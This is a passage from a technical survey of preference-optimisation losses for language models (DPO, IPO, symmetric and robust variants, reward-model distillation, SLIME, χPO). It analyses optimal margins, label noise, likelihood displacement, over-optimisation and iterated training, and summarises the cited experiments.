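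A value of $\beta$ chosen for one of these losses can't be reused directly for another. Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as $(z-1)^2$, which puts the target at $1/\beta$ instead of the IPO paper's $1/(2\beta)$, so their $\beta$ is twice as large for the same target. Even with matching definitions, the same $\beta$ restrains the margin by a different amount under each loss. Near a margin of zero, any smooth $f$ is approximately a parabola, and comparing the parabolas for DPO and IPO shows that DPO starts out like IPO with a quarter of the $\beta$. The best margins for the two losses therefore differ by a factor of about four when preferences are nearly evenly split.

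### Three meanings of "bounded"

A loss can limit the pull of a label in three ways. If the best margin is finite, a one-sided label stops pulling once the margin reaches it. If the loss is bounded above, a single badly wrong pair can add only a limited amount to the total loss. If the gradient is bounded, each pair has a limited pull in any one step. The next table adds two losses that come up later, the sigmoid and the ramp (a straight slope between two flat ends).

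| Loss | $f(z)$, up to a constant factor | Best margin on a one-sided pair | Ceiling on the loss | Ceiling on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | Infinite | No | Yes |
| DPO with label smoothing | $(1-\varepsilon)\log(1+e^{-z})+\varepsilon\log(1+e^{z})$ | $\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ | No | Yes |
| IPO | $(z-\tfrac12)^2$ | $1/(2\beta)$ | No | No |
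| Hinge | $\max(0,1-z)$ | $1/\beta$ or anything above | No | Yes |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{z})$ | Infinite | Yes | Yes |
| Ramp | $\max(0,\min(1,\tfrac12-\tfrac12z))$ | $1/\beta$ or anything above | Yes | Yes |

IPO has a finite target margin, but its loss and gradient grow without limit as the margin moves away from that target. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, but it keeps falling as the margin grows.

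The difference matters most for pairs that the policy ranks against their label. The table below shows how hard each loss pulls on a pair at $\beta=0.1$, as a multiple of its pull at the start of training. Negative numbers mean the loss pulls the margin back down.

| Loss | $h=-50$ | $h=-20$ | $h=0$ | $h=20$ | $h=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| DPO with 10% label smoothing | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
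| IPO | 11 | 5 | 1 | −3 | −9 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.03 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

IPO limits the pull of labels that the policy already agrees with, but it gives the strongest pull to the labels that the policy contradicts most, some of which will be wrong. The ramp loss has all three limits, but it gives no pull to any pair whose margin is outside the range from −10 to 10 nats.

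The experiments in *Generalized Preference Optimization* suggest that the choice of $f$ matters little in practice once $\beta$ is tuned. The researchers relabelled a summarisation dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, then trained small policies with six losses over a range of $\beta$. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. All six losses peaked at about the same win rate and KL divergence, but at different values of $\beta$. The squared loss and a truncated version of it did best at around 1, and the others mostly at around 10. With the original human labels and PaLM 2 as the judge, every loss did best at $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, again with similar peaks. Neither test added wrong labels, though, which is where the shape of $f$ should matter most.

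### Label smoothing

The easiest way to give DPO a finite target is to assume that every label has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The loss then becomes a weighted average of the DPO loss for the recorded label and the DPO loss for the opposite label.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits this method, conservative DPO, to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. Its loss has the same form as the DPO loss when raters disagree, with $1-\varepsilon$ as the share who agree with the label. If the assumed error rate $\varepsilon$ is 10 per cent and $\beta=0.1$, the loss is therefore lowest at a margin of $\log(9)/0.1$, or about 22 nats.

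This is still more than four times IPO's target of 5 nats at the same $\beta$. One could bring it down to 5 nats by assuming that 38 per cent of labels are wrong or, more sensibly, by raising $\beta$ to 0.44. Unlike in plain DPO, raising $\beta$ now lowers the target for a one-sided pair.

DPO's gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta h)$, leaving out the constant factor $\beta$, and label smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from this weight. Once the recorded label's probability under the implicit reward exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, the weight turns negative and the update shrinks the margin.

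Label smoothing doesn't undo real labelling errors, however. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, a unanimous preference already looks like a 90–10 split in the data, and smoothing blurs it further, to 82–18. Chowdhury and colleagues correct in the other direction. Their robust DPO subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(h)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

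Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss. When labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the $\mathcal{L}(-h)$ terms cancel on average, leaving the DPO loss for the correct label.

But this is a poor remedy for drift, because the weight on each pair becomes $\sigma(-\beta h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which never reaches zero. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ it stays above 0.125, a quarter of DPO's initial weight, however large the margin gets. The correction relies on wrong labels cancelling out across many similar pairs. If the network can memorise each pair separately, they don't cancel, and robust DPO pushes one-sided pairs apart even harder than DPO does.

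### Losses that random errors leave unchanged

Some losses tolerate random label errors even when the error rate is unknown. A loss $f$ is symmetric if $f(z)+f(-z)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every $z$. The sigmoid loss is symmetric because $\sigma(-z)+\sigma(z)=1$, and the ramp loss is symmetric too.

Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the pair. A wrong label turns $f(z)$ into $f(-z)$, so the average loss on a pair is

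$$(1-\varepsilon)f(z)+\varepsilon f(-z)=(1-\varepsilon)f(z)+\varepsilon\,(K-f(z))=(1-2\varepsilon)f(z)+\varepsilon K$$

Averaged over all pairs, the noisy loss is the clean loss multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, plus a constant. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the multiplier is positive, and the same policy minimises both losses. This result has long been known in classification. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build on it in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, where they propose SymPO, a method that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one.

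The logistic loss fails the condition because $f(z)+f(-z)$ grows with the size of the margin, so errors pull the best margin towards zero. The squared loss also fails, but random errors multiply all of IPO's best margins by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, just as a larger $\beta$ would.

Symmetric losses, however, do not distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a response, the average sigmoid loss is $0.2f(z)$ plus a constant, and it keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas DPO and IPO would both stop at a finite margin. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the ranking of responses but not the size of the differences between them. Switching to a sigmoid loss because the policy has drifted too far may therefore make the drift worse, unless something else, such as a shorter run, limits it.

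These losses also give little gradient on hard pairs, whose labels the policy strongly contradicts. At a margin of −50 nats, the gradient of the sigmoid loss is only 3 per cent of its starting size. Every margin starts at zero, so a pair reaches −50 when training on other pairs lowers its margin. The small gradient is useful if the pair's label is wrong, but if the label is right and the prompt is unusual, the policy learns little from the kind of pair it most needs to learn from. KTO makes a similar trade-off with single responses, because its value function is also a sigmoid.

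This problem can be worse without a reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) maximises the policy's probability of picking the preferred response when choosing between the two. That probability is $\sigma(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x))$, so the loss is also a sigmoid. To limit drift, the method keeps training the policy on its earlier fine-tuning and pretraining data. Without a reference model, the difference in log-probabilities doesn't start at zero. If the preferred response is longer and starts out 20 nats less likely than the rejected one, it gets almost no gradient even at the first step.

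Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, look for a middle way. Their gradient weight is proportional to

$$\sigma(-z)+\alpha\,\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$$

which is DPO's weight plus $\alpha$ times the sigmoid loss's. For $\alpha$ above 1, the weight falls on strongly contradicted pairs but never reaches zero. At $\alpha=5$, it levels off at 56 per cent of its peak. The full method also repeatedly drops the pairs with the highest loss, on the theory that many are mislabelled. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) goes further with Hölder-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence behind the DPO loss with a more robust measure. The influence of a mislabelled pair then fades to zero as the pair becomes more extreme, and the method can also identify likely mislabels.

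The proof for symmetric losses assumes that every pair has the same error rate, but Nishimori and colleagues point out that raters make more mistakes when two responses are similar. If each pair has its own error rate $\varepsilon$ below one half, the same algebra multiplies each pair's loss by its own $1-2\varepsilon$, so contested pairs count for less but still train the model toward the correct preference.

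Systematic bias is harder to deal with. Nishimori and colleagues argue that one-sided errors reduce to the random case, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. This works for a rater who tends to click on the left-hand response, if the on-screen order is random. But it fails for their example of a rater who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality, because swapping the responses doesn't change which model wrote them. Every pair in which GPT-3.5 did better would still have the wrong label, so the correct preference would never appear in the data and no loss could recover it.

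### Tests with flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually preferred. They trained a small network for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs. With no flipped labels, the network picked the larger digit 90 per cent of the time when trained with the logistic loss and 91 per cent with the sigmoid loss. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, those rates fell to 66 and 81 per cent.

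They then fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 20,000 pairs each from Anthropic HH, which contains human preferences about chatbot responses, and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o mini compared the resulting responses with reference responses. The table gives win rates in per cent by share of flipped labels.

| Loss | HH, 0% flipped | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
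|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss, without filtering | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss did better than DPO throughout, but more than half of its lead with 40 per cent of labels flipped was already there with no labels flipped. This may be because the original labels contained many errors, or because the sigmoid loss suited $\beta=0.1$, which the researchers used for every method without tuning. The significance tests don't settle this, because the ten random seeds varied only the sampling of responses, not the training.

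Neither label smoothing nor robust DPO helped, even though robust DPO was given the true error rate. Plain DPO lost only about five points with 40 per cent of labels flipped.

Liang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10-point rise in the error rate can cut DPO's win rate by 30 per cent, so the damage depends on the set-up. The damage was probably mild here partly because training lasted a single epoch. The network was trained on each wrong label once and had little chance to memorise it, whereas the digit network was trained on each one 100 times.

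Run length also limits how far the proofs apply, because they describe the policy that minimises the loss, and real runs usually stop well before reaching it. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li) instead analyses training that stops after a finite number of steps, for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC.

### A separate target for each pair

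IPO gives every one-sided pair the same target, whether the preferred response is slightly better or far better. A reward model can supply a different target for each pair. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train one on the preference data, score both responses, and fit the policy to the difference:

$$\big(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)-\beta h\big)^2$$

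The target margin is the difference in scores divided by $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a difference of 0.3 gives a target of 3 nats and a difference of 2 gives 20, while IPO's target is 5 in both cases. IPO is the special case in which the preferred response always scores higher by the same amount.

This restores the safeguard that DPO lost by dropping the reward model. It requires an extra training run, but developers can compute all the scores in advance, and the policy's training is otherwise almost the same as in DPO. The pairs don't need labels at this stage.

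Separate targets also avoid an oddity of IPO that Fisch and colleagues point out, where a label that confirms one action's lead over another can shrink that lead. In the three-action bandit from the previous section, A's lead over C is 6.7 nats at $\beta=0.1$, but it would be 10 nats without the label for A over C. Targets from a single reward model can't conflict in this way, because the score difference between A and C equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

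Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries with a deliberate length bias. They relabelled the data with an "oracle" reward model, which they also used to evaluate the results, and built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20 to 80 per cent of the time. They tuned $\beta$ for every method. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO. The best was usually an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. Building such an ensemble requires knowing which bias to look for. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement.

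Without a deliberate bias, distillation helped little. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the ensemble beat the starting model 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for DPO. Distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO head to head.

Another option is to keep the logistic loss and replace each label with a predicted probability. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) trains a separate preference model and distils its probabilities into the policy. This works like label smoothing with a different rate for each pair. Zhang proves that the policy's error has a tighter bound than under DPO with ordinary labels, because the predicted probabilities are less noisy than individual labels.

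*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) uses a reward model to change the target for each pair. It multiplies the pair's DPO loss by a weight meant to make the best value of $\beta h$ equal to $c\,d$, where $d$ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. The coefficient $c$ is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. With $c=4$, a close pair with $d=0.5$ gets a target of $\beta h = 2$, which means $h = 20$ nats at $\beta=0.1$.

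These targets exist only when the loss is averaged over labels in both directions. If a pair has one label and the network memorises it, the weight only rescales the loss, which still has no minimum. The formula also fails for clear pairs. To keep training stable, Rho sets the weight to 1 for labels that strongly contradict the reward model, and this cancels most of the intended damping. With $d=8$ and $c=0.2$, the target should be 1.6, but the loss as defined is lowest at 7.8. In general, the damping can't lower the target more than $\log 2$, or about 0.69, below $d$.

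The experiments fit this account. Rho fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on summaries and measured net win rates (wins minus losses). Against the starting model, strengthening the close pairs alone scored 80 to 83 per cent, damping the clear pairs alone scored 48 to 52, and DPO scored 42 to 45. The full method beat DPO by 31 to 35 points and IPO by 65 to 68. The gap with IPO is surprisingly large, given how similarly Tang and colleagues' tuned losses performed. Rho tried only three values of $\beta$ for each method, from 0.01 to 0.1, which may not have suited IPO.

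Rho also reversed the labels of 30 per cent of the training pairs, choosing pairs with a large difference in scores. The method's gradients stayed as stable as DPO's, while those of a version without the cap on the weight became very unstable. The test measured only gradient size, so it's still unknown whether models trained with this method write better summaries than models trained with DPO when many labels are wrong.

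## Checking a paired run for what the margin does not control

Because IPO, DPO and most of their relatives depend only on the margin, a run can hit its target and still go wrong. A few other measurements are worth recording during training:

| Measurement | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio of preferred responses | Above zero, they are more likely than under the reference model. Below zero, other responses have gained their probability. |
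| Log-ratio of rejected responses | Normally below zero. Above zero, the policy is moving towards both responses, perhaps because they share a lot of text. |
| KL divergence, on responses the policy writes | Never negative, apart from sampling noise. If it grows while the margin stands still, the policy is drifting on responses outside the data. |
| Average length of those responses | A steady rise suggests that the policy has learned to write more instead of better. |
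| Win rate against a fixed model, at several checkpoints | If it falls while the loss is still improving, training has gone on too long. |

TRL logs the first two, multiplied by $\beta$, as `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`, so a logged value of −0.3 at $\beta=0.1$ means −3 nats. The other three require generating responses, which offline training does not otherwise do. A few hundred held-out prompts are enough for rough estimates. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points.

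### One margin, two log-ratios

A margin of 5 nats can come from log-ratios of +1 and −4, which make the preferred response 2.7 times as likely as before training and the rejected one about 1/55 as likely. It can also come from −3 and −8, which make the preferred response about 1/20 as likely and the rejected one about 1/3000. At $\beta=0.1$, the IPO loss is zero in both cases, even though in the second case both responses have lost nearly all their probability to unlabelled responses.

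Some loss is normal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeat an earlier argument for this. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, which makes those responses roughly a sample from it. Over samples from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

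which is never positive. The same formula applies when both responses in a pair come from the reference model. Their log-ratios then average zero or less, so on new prompts the preferred responses can gain at most half of the margin.

### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for runs in which the loss improves while the preferred responses become less likely on average. They first tested a single prompt, which asked whether the model would make a certain statement, with two one-token answers. When they used IPO to train OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01. The tokens that gained probability included "Yes" and "Sure". In five other combinations of model and answers, the fall was between 0.01 and 0.25.

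Each of these figures is the largest fall between any two training steps, so it may not describe where the run ended. In the matching DPO runs, "Yes" gained 0.40 in the first five steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on "no" with a leading space, which is harmless.

Displacement happens because tokens share a representation. The network turns the text so far into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, and a token's score is the inner product of $\mathbf{h}$ with that token's own vector $\mathbf{W}$. Training on this pair moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{\text{No}}-\mathbf{W}_{\text{Never}}$, which changes the score of any other token $z$ in proportion to

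$$\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\;\mathbf{W}_{\text{No}}-\mathbf{W}_{\text{Never}}\rangle$$

If the two answers have similar vectors, their shared part mostly cancels out, and the remainder may point towards a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

Razin and colleagues prove that, in this one-pair setting, the preferred token could never lose probability if $\mathbf{h}$ stayed fixed and training changed only the token vectors. The same algebra applies to a policy with one adjustable number per response, like the bandits in the IPO paper, so this kind of displacement couldn't have appeared in those bandits.

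With longer responses, DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often, even when the only purpose of the training is to make it refuse. Razin and colleagues took about 370 unsafe prompts and sampled two responses to each from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such prompts. They labelled refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. In over 70 per cent of pairs, both responses were refusals. After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma.

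They report the same pattern with IPO. This table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses, in nats.

| Training data | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −73.4 | −48.1 | −65.9 |
| Original pairs, plus a fine-tuning term in the loss | +20.2 | +10.1 | +28.6 | +20.3 |
| Other models' responses, always a refusal against a compliant answer | +54.6 | +27.4 | +24.9 | +26.2 |
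| The 5 per cent of original pairs with the least similar responses | −45.7 | −45.9 | −27.7 | −29.2 |

The IPO runs used $\beta=0.01$, which gives a target margin of 50 nats under the IPO paper's formula. If a Gemma model met this target with its preferred responses at −73 nats, its rejected responses would be at −123 nats. The larger falls under IPO are weak evidence that IPO is worse than DPO, because results varied a lot between the three runs of each kind and the researchers reused DPO's learning rates for IPO.

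The last row shows that a falling log-ratio doesn't prove harm. The preferred responses still lost 28 to 46 nats, yet with DPO this data raised refusal rates more than the fine-tuning term did. Presumably the probability went to other refusals. When the preferred log-ratio falls a long way, the next step is to read some of the policy's responses.

### Keeping the preferred response likely

To find the least similar pairs, Razin and colleagues used the model's own hidden vectors. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

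$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

and computing it takes one pass over the data, with no training. To test the score, they trained models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Groups with higher scores always lost more log-probability, and the score gave similar results for IPO on another dataset, AlpacaFarm. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the loss. Scores tend to be high when the rejected response is the longer one, so for filtering they used a version that adjusts for length.

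However, the filter discards most of the data, which few people who have paid for human labels will want to do. It left fewer than 20 pairs in the refusal experiment, and refusal rates dropped again when the researchers kept more than 15 per cent of the data.

Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, $-c\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, keeps all the data and directly encourages the model to make the preferred response likely. The appropriate weight $c$ depends on the loss. Razin and colleagues settled on 0.1 and 1 for DPO but 1,000 for IPO, and found that small weights had no noticeable effect on IPO. This makes sense because IPO's initial gradient at $\beta=0.01$ is 2,000 times DPO's at $\beta=0.1$.

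Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, build a complete loss around this idea and drop the reference model. Their loss has three parts. One is the fine-tuning term. Another penalises rejected tokens that become too unlikely, since a bad response usually still contains good grammar and some correct reasoning. For a token with probability $q$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\big[\log\big(1+e^{-\log q-\delta}\big)\big]^{p}$$

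with $\delta=1.25$ and $p=2.5$. This comes to 0.04 for a token with a probability of 90 per cent, 0.4 at 29 per cent and 21 at 1 per cent. The last part widens the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, and switches off completely once the gap reaches 1.5 nats.

Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three small base models on part of UltraFeedback and then trained them with each loss on the rest. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard scores are percentage win rates on difficult prompts.

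| Model | MT-Bench: fine-tuned only | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: SLIME | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.56 | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.71 | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

SLIME's gains on MT-Bench are clear, but the differences on Arena-Hard are mostly within the margin of error. On Gemma, removing the fine-tuning term lowered the MT-Bench score most, from 6.15 to 5.21, and removing the penalty on rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74. This supports the idea that it helps to keep the preferred response's probability high. But the comparison used DPO at a single $\beta$ and didn't include IPO, or DPO with a fine-tuning term, which would be the natural baseline. SLIME also has seven settings of its own to choose, and because it has no reference model, its loss doesn't directly limit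 the KL divergence.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

A positive margin means that the policy has moved towards the preferred response, relative to the reference model. It doesn't mean that the policy now finds that response more likely than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out when the order stays wrong. Let

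$$c=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

be the reference model's lead for the preferred response, which is negative if it favours the other one. The policy's lead is $c+h$. When the IPO loss is zero, the margin $h$ is exactly $1/(2\beta)$, so the policy still ranks the pair wrongly whenever

$$c<-\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model assigns the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −48, so $c=-12$. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target adds 5 nats to this difference, bringing it to −7. The loss is then zero, but the policy still assigns the rejected response about 1,100 times the probability of the preferred one. Reversing the order at the target would require $\beta$ below about 0.042. If instead $c=-3$, reaching the target reverses the order, and any loss below $(5-3)^2=4$ guarantees that the preferred response is more likely.

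The DPO loss on a one-sided pair has no minimum, so in principle DPO eventually corrects any such pair that the reference model ranks wrongly, but in practice it rarely does so. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's human preference data. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the policy had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Zephyr, which had a positive margin on every training pair, ranked only 42 per cent of the pairs in an AlpacaFarm validation set correctly, or 54 per cent after adjusting for length.

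Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and length explains part of why pairs are ordered wrongly. A good answer with 40 extra tokens, at −1 nat each, starts 40 nats behind, and the policy doesn't need to make up that difference. The KL penalty is also meant to preserve some of the reference model's ranking of responses. A wrong order matters more when the responses are about equally long and the policy actually generates the bad one. Chen and colleagues suggest giving each pair a margin that depends on $c$, but this would push hardest on the preferred responses that are least likely under the reference model. Starting from a better reference model, or collecting new pairs from the current policy, seems safer.

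### Win rates that peak during training

More training can make a policy worse even while its loss improves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in reinforcement learning, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second, imperfect reward model on its labels, then trained the policy to score well on the second model. Pushing that score too high can lower the gold-standard score, which is called over-optimisation.

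Direct losses have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, at four checkpoints during training and again at the end.

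With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak KL penalty reached their highest win rates after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. IPO over-optimised the least. It reached a lower KL divergence than the other losses at the same $\beta$, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation.

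This is the best evidence here that IPO's finite target helps with real language models, but it is limited. The formulas partly predict a lower KL divergence at the same $\beta$, and in *Generalized Preference Optimization* the losses reached about the same highest win rate. The labels also came from one summarisation dataset, where a small policy can quickly learn all there is to learn.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from the reinforcement learning work, $d\,(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants. This formula had half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data show a peak but not the exact shape of the curve.

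The training logs were little help in finding the peak. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs with a positive margin had little connection with the win rate. IPO showed a weak connection, but only because larger models did better on both. Chen and colleagues similarly found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in a DPO run and then moved in opposite directions, while the loss on test data was still falling. It is therefore worth saving checkpoints at least every quarter of an epoch and choosing between them by win rate.

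Length needs a separate check because a low KL divergence doesn't rule out padding. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a policy's responses predicted their log-ratios best in the smallest models and in runs that stayed close to the reference model. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

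Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself instead of its logarithm. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, it contributes 6.9 to the average in the KL divergence but 1,000 to the one in the chi-squared divergence. Repeating DPO's derivation with both penalties, suitably scaled, replaces each log-ratio $r$ in the loss with

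$$r+e^{r}$$

The new term matters only for responses that have become more likely. With log-ratios of +1 for the preferred response and −4 for the rejected one, it raises the effective margin from 5 to 7.7. With −3 and −8, the margin stays at about 5. The loss therefore rewards raising the preferred response's probability more than lowering the rejected one's. However, in this simple form, a one-sided label still pushes the rejected response's log-ratio down without limit.

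Huang and colleagues prove that their method, χPO, avoids over-optimisation as long as the data cover the responses of the good policy one hopes to match. Weaker guarantees require data that cover the responses of every candidate policy. The proof makes χPO a reasonable option when only a fixed dataset is available, but measuring its gain over a well-tuned $\beta$ would require win rates on real models.

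### How the choice of compared responses changes IPO's answer

IPO's win rates depend on the distribution $\mu$ that supplied the dataset's responses, so changing $\mu$ can change which response IPO favours, even if every rater's opinion stays the same. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this in detail in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 95 per cent prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each of the other two. But if the dataset draws all three equally often, IPO favours B, because B beats C more often than A does, giving B a win rate of 0.62 against A's 0.57. If C makes up a tenth of the responses, and A and B share the rest equally, the win rates are 0.56 for A and 0.50 for B, and IPO favours A.

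Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed $\mu$ always puts the majority's favourite first, but that whenever there is such a favourite, some $\mu$ does. Drawing good responses more often tends to help. Any $\mu$ preserves the ranking if preferences never get weaker as responses get further apart in it. This condition holds under the Bradley-Terry model but fails in the example, where A beats C less often than B does.

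Even when $\mu$ doesn't change the order of the responses, it affects the size of the margins. For example, three responses might have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −5, so two are good and one is terrible. If the terrible response makes up 90 per cent of the dataset's responses, the two good ones have nearly the same win rate, and at $\beta=0.1$ IPO's optimal margin between them is only 0.27 nats. If the terrible response makes up 10 per cent, the margin is 2.1 nats. With accurate preference shares, DPO's optimal margin would be 10 nats in both cases. Training with IPO on a dataset full of easy comparisons therefore teaches the policy to avoid bad answers, but teaches it little about which good answers to prefer.

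### Training on the model's own responses

Many developers train in rounds: the current policy writes new responses, raters compare them, and training starts again. Chen and colleagues model this with two settings. The first, $\lambda$, is the share of compared responses that come from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source. The second, $\alpha$, controls how closely the reference model follows the current policy, from 0 for a reference model that never changes to 1 for one that is replaced every round. (Their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one used here.)

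Replacing the reference model removes the limit of $1/\beta$ on IPO's best margin. If each round's policy becomes the next reference model, the margins add up. Ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ with unchanged win rates are equivalent to one round at $\beta=0.01$. For values of $\alpha$ below 1, the limit over many rounds is

$$\frac{1}{\beta(1-\alpha)}$$

which is 100 nats at $\alpha=0.9$. Chen and colleagues prove that at $\alpha=1$, when preferences have the consistent order described above, the policy ends up giving all its probability to one response. Mixing in responses from a fixed source doesn't prevent this.

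Cyclic preferences cause a different problem. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a share of $\tfrac12+a$, and all three start out equally likely under the fixed reference and sampling distributions. The sensible answer is to keep them equal. But if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

then any small departure from equality makes the policy circle around it from round to round without settling. With 75 per cent majorities, a fixed reference model and all responses drawn from the current policy, the left side is 2.1 at $\beta=0.1$, so the policy oscillates. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 or drawing half the responses from a fixed source brings it down to 0.52, which is stable.

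To see how common these problems might be, Chen and colleagues turned ratings from HelpSteer, a public feedback dataset, into preferences among four responses per prompt. They simulated 3,000 rounds for each of 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 consistently ordered ones. Higher $\alpha$ and lower $\beta$ produced larger oscillations in the cyclic cases and more concentrated policies in the ordered ones. The formulas therefore hold beyond hand-picked examples, but the simulations don't show how often real training fails. The researchers compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, which makes cycles more likely. Each simulated policy also consisted of only four probabilities, solved exactly in every round, whereas a real round stops early and affects thousands of prompts at once.

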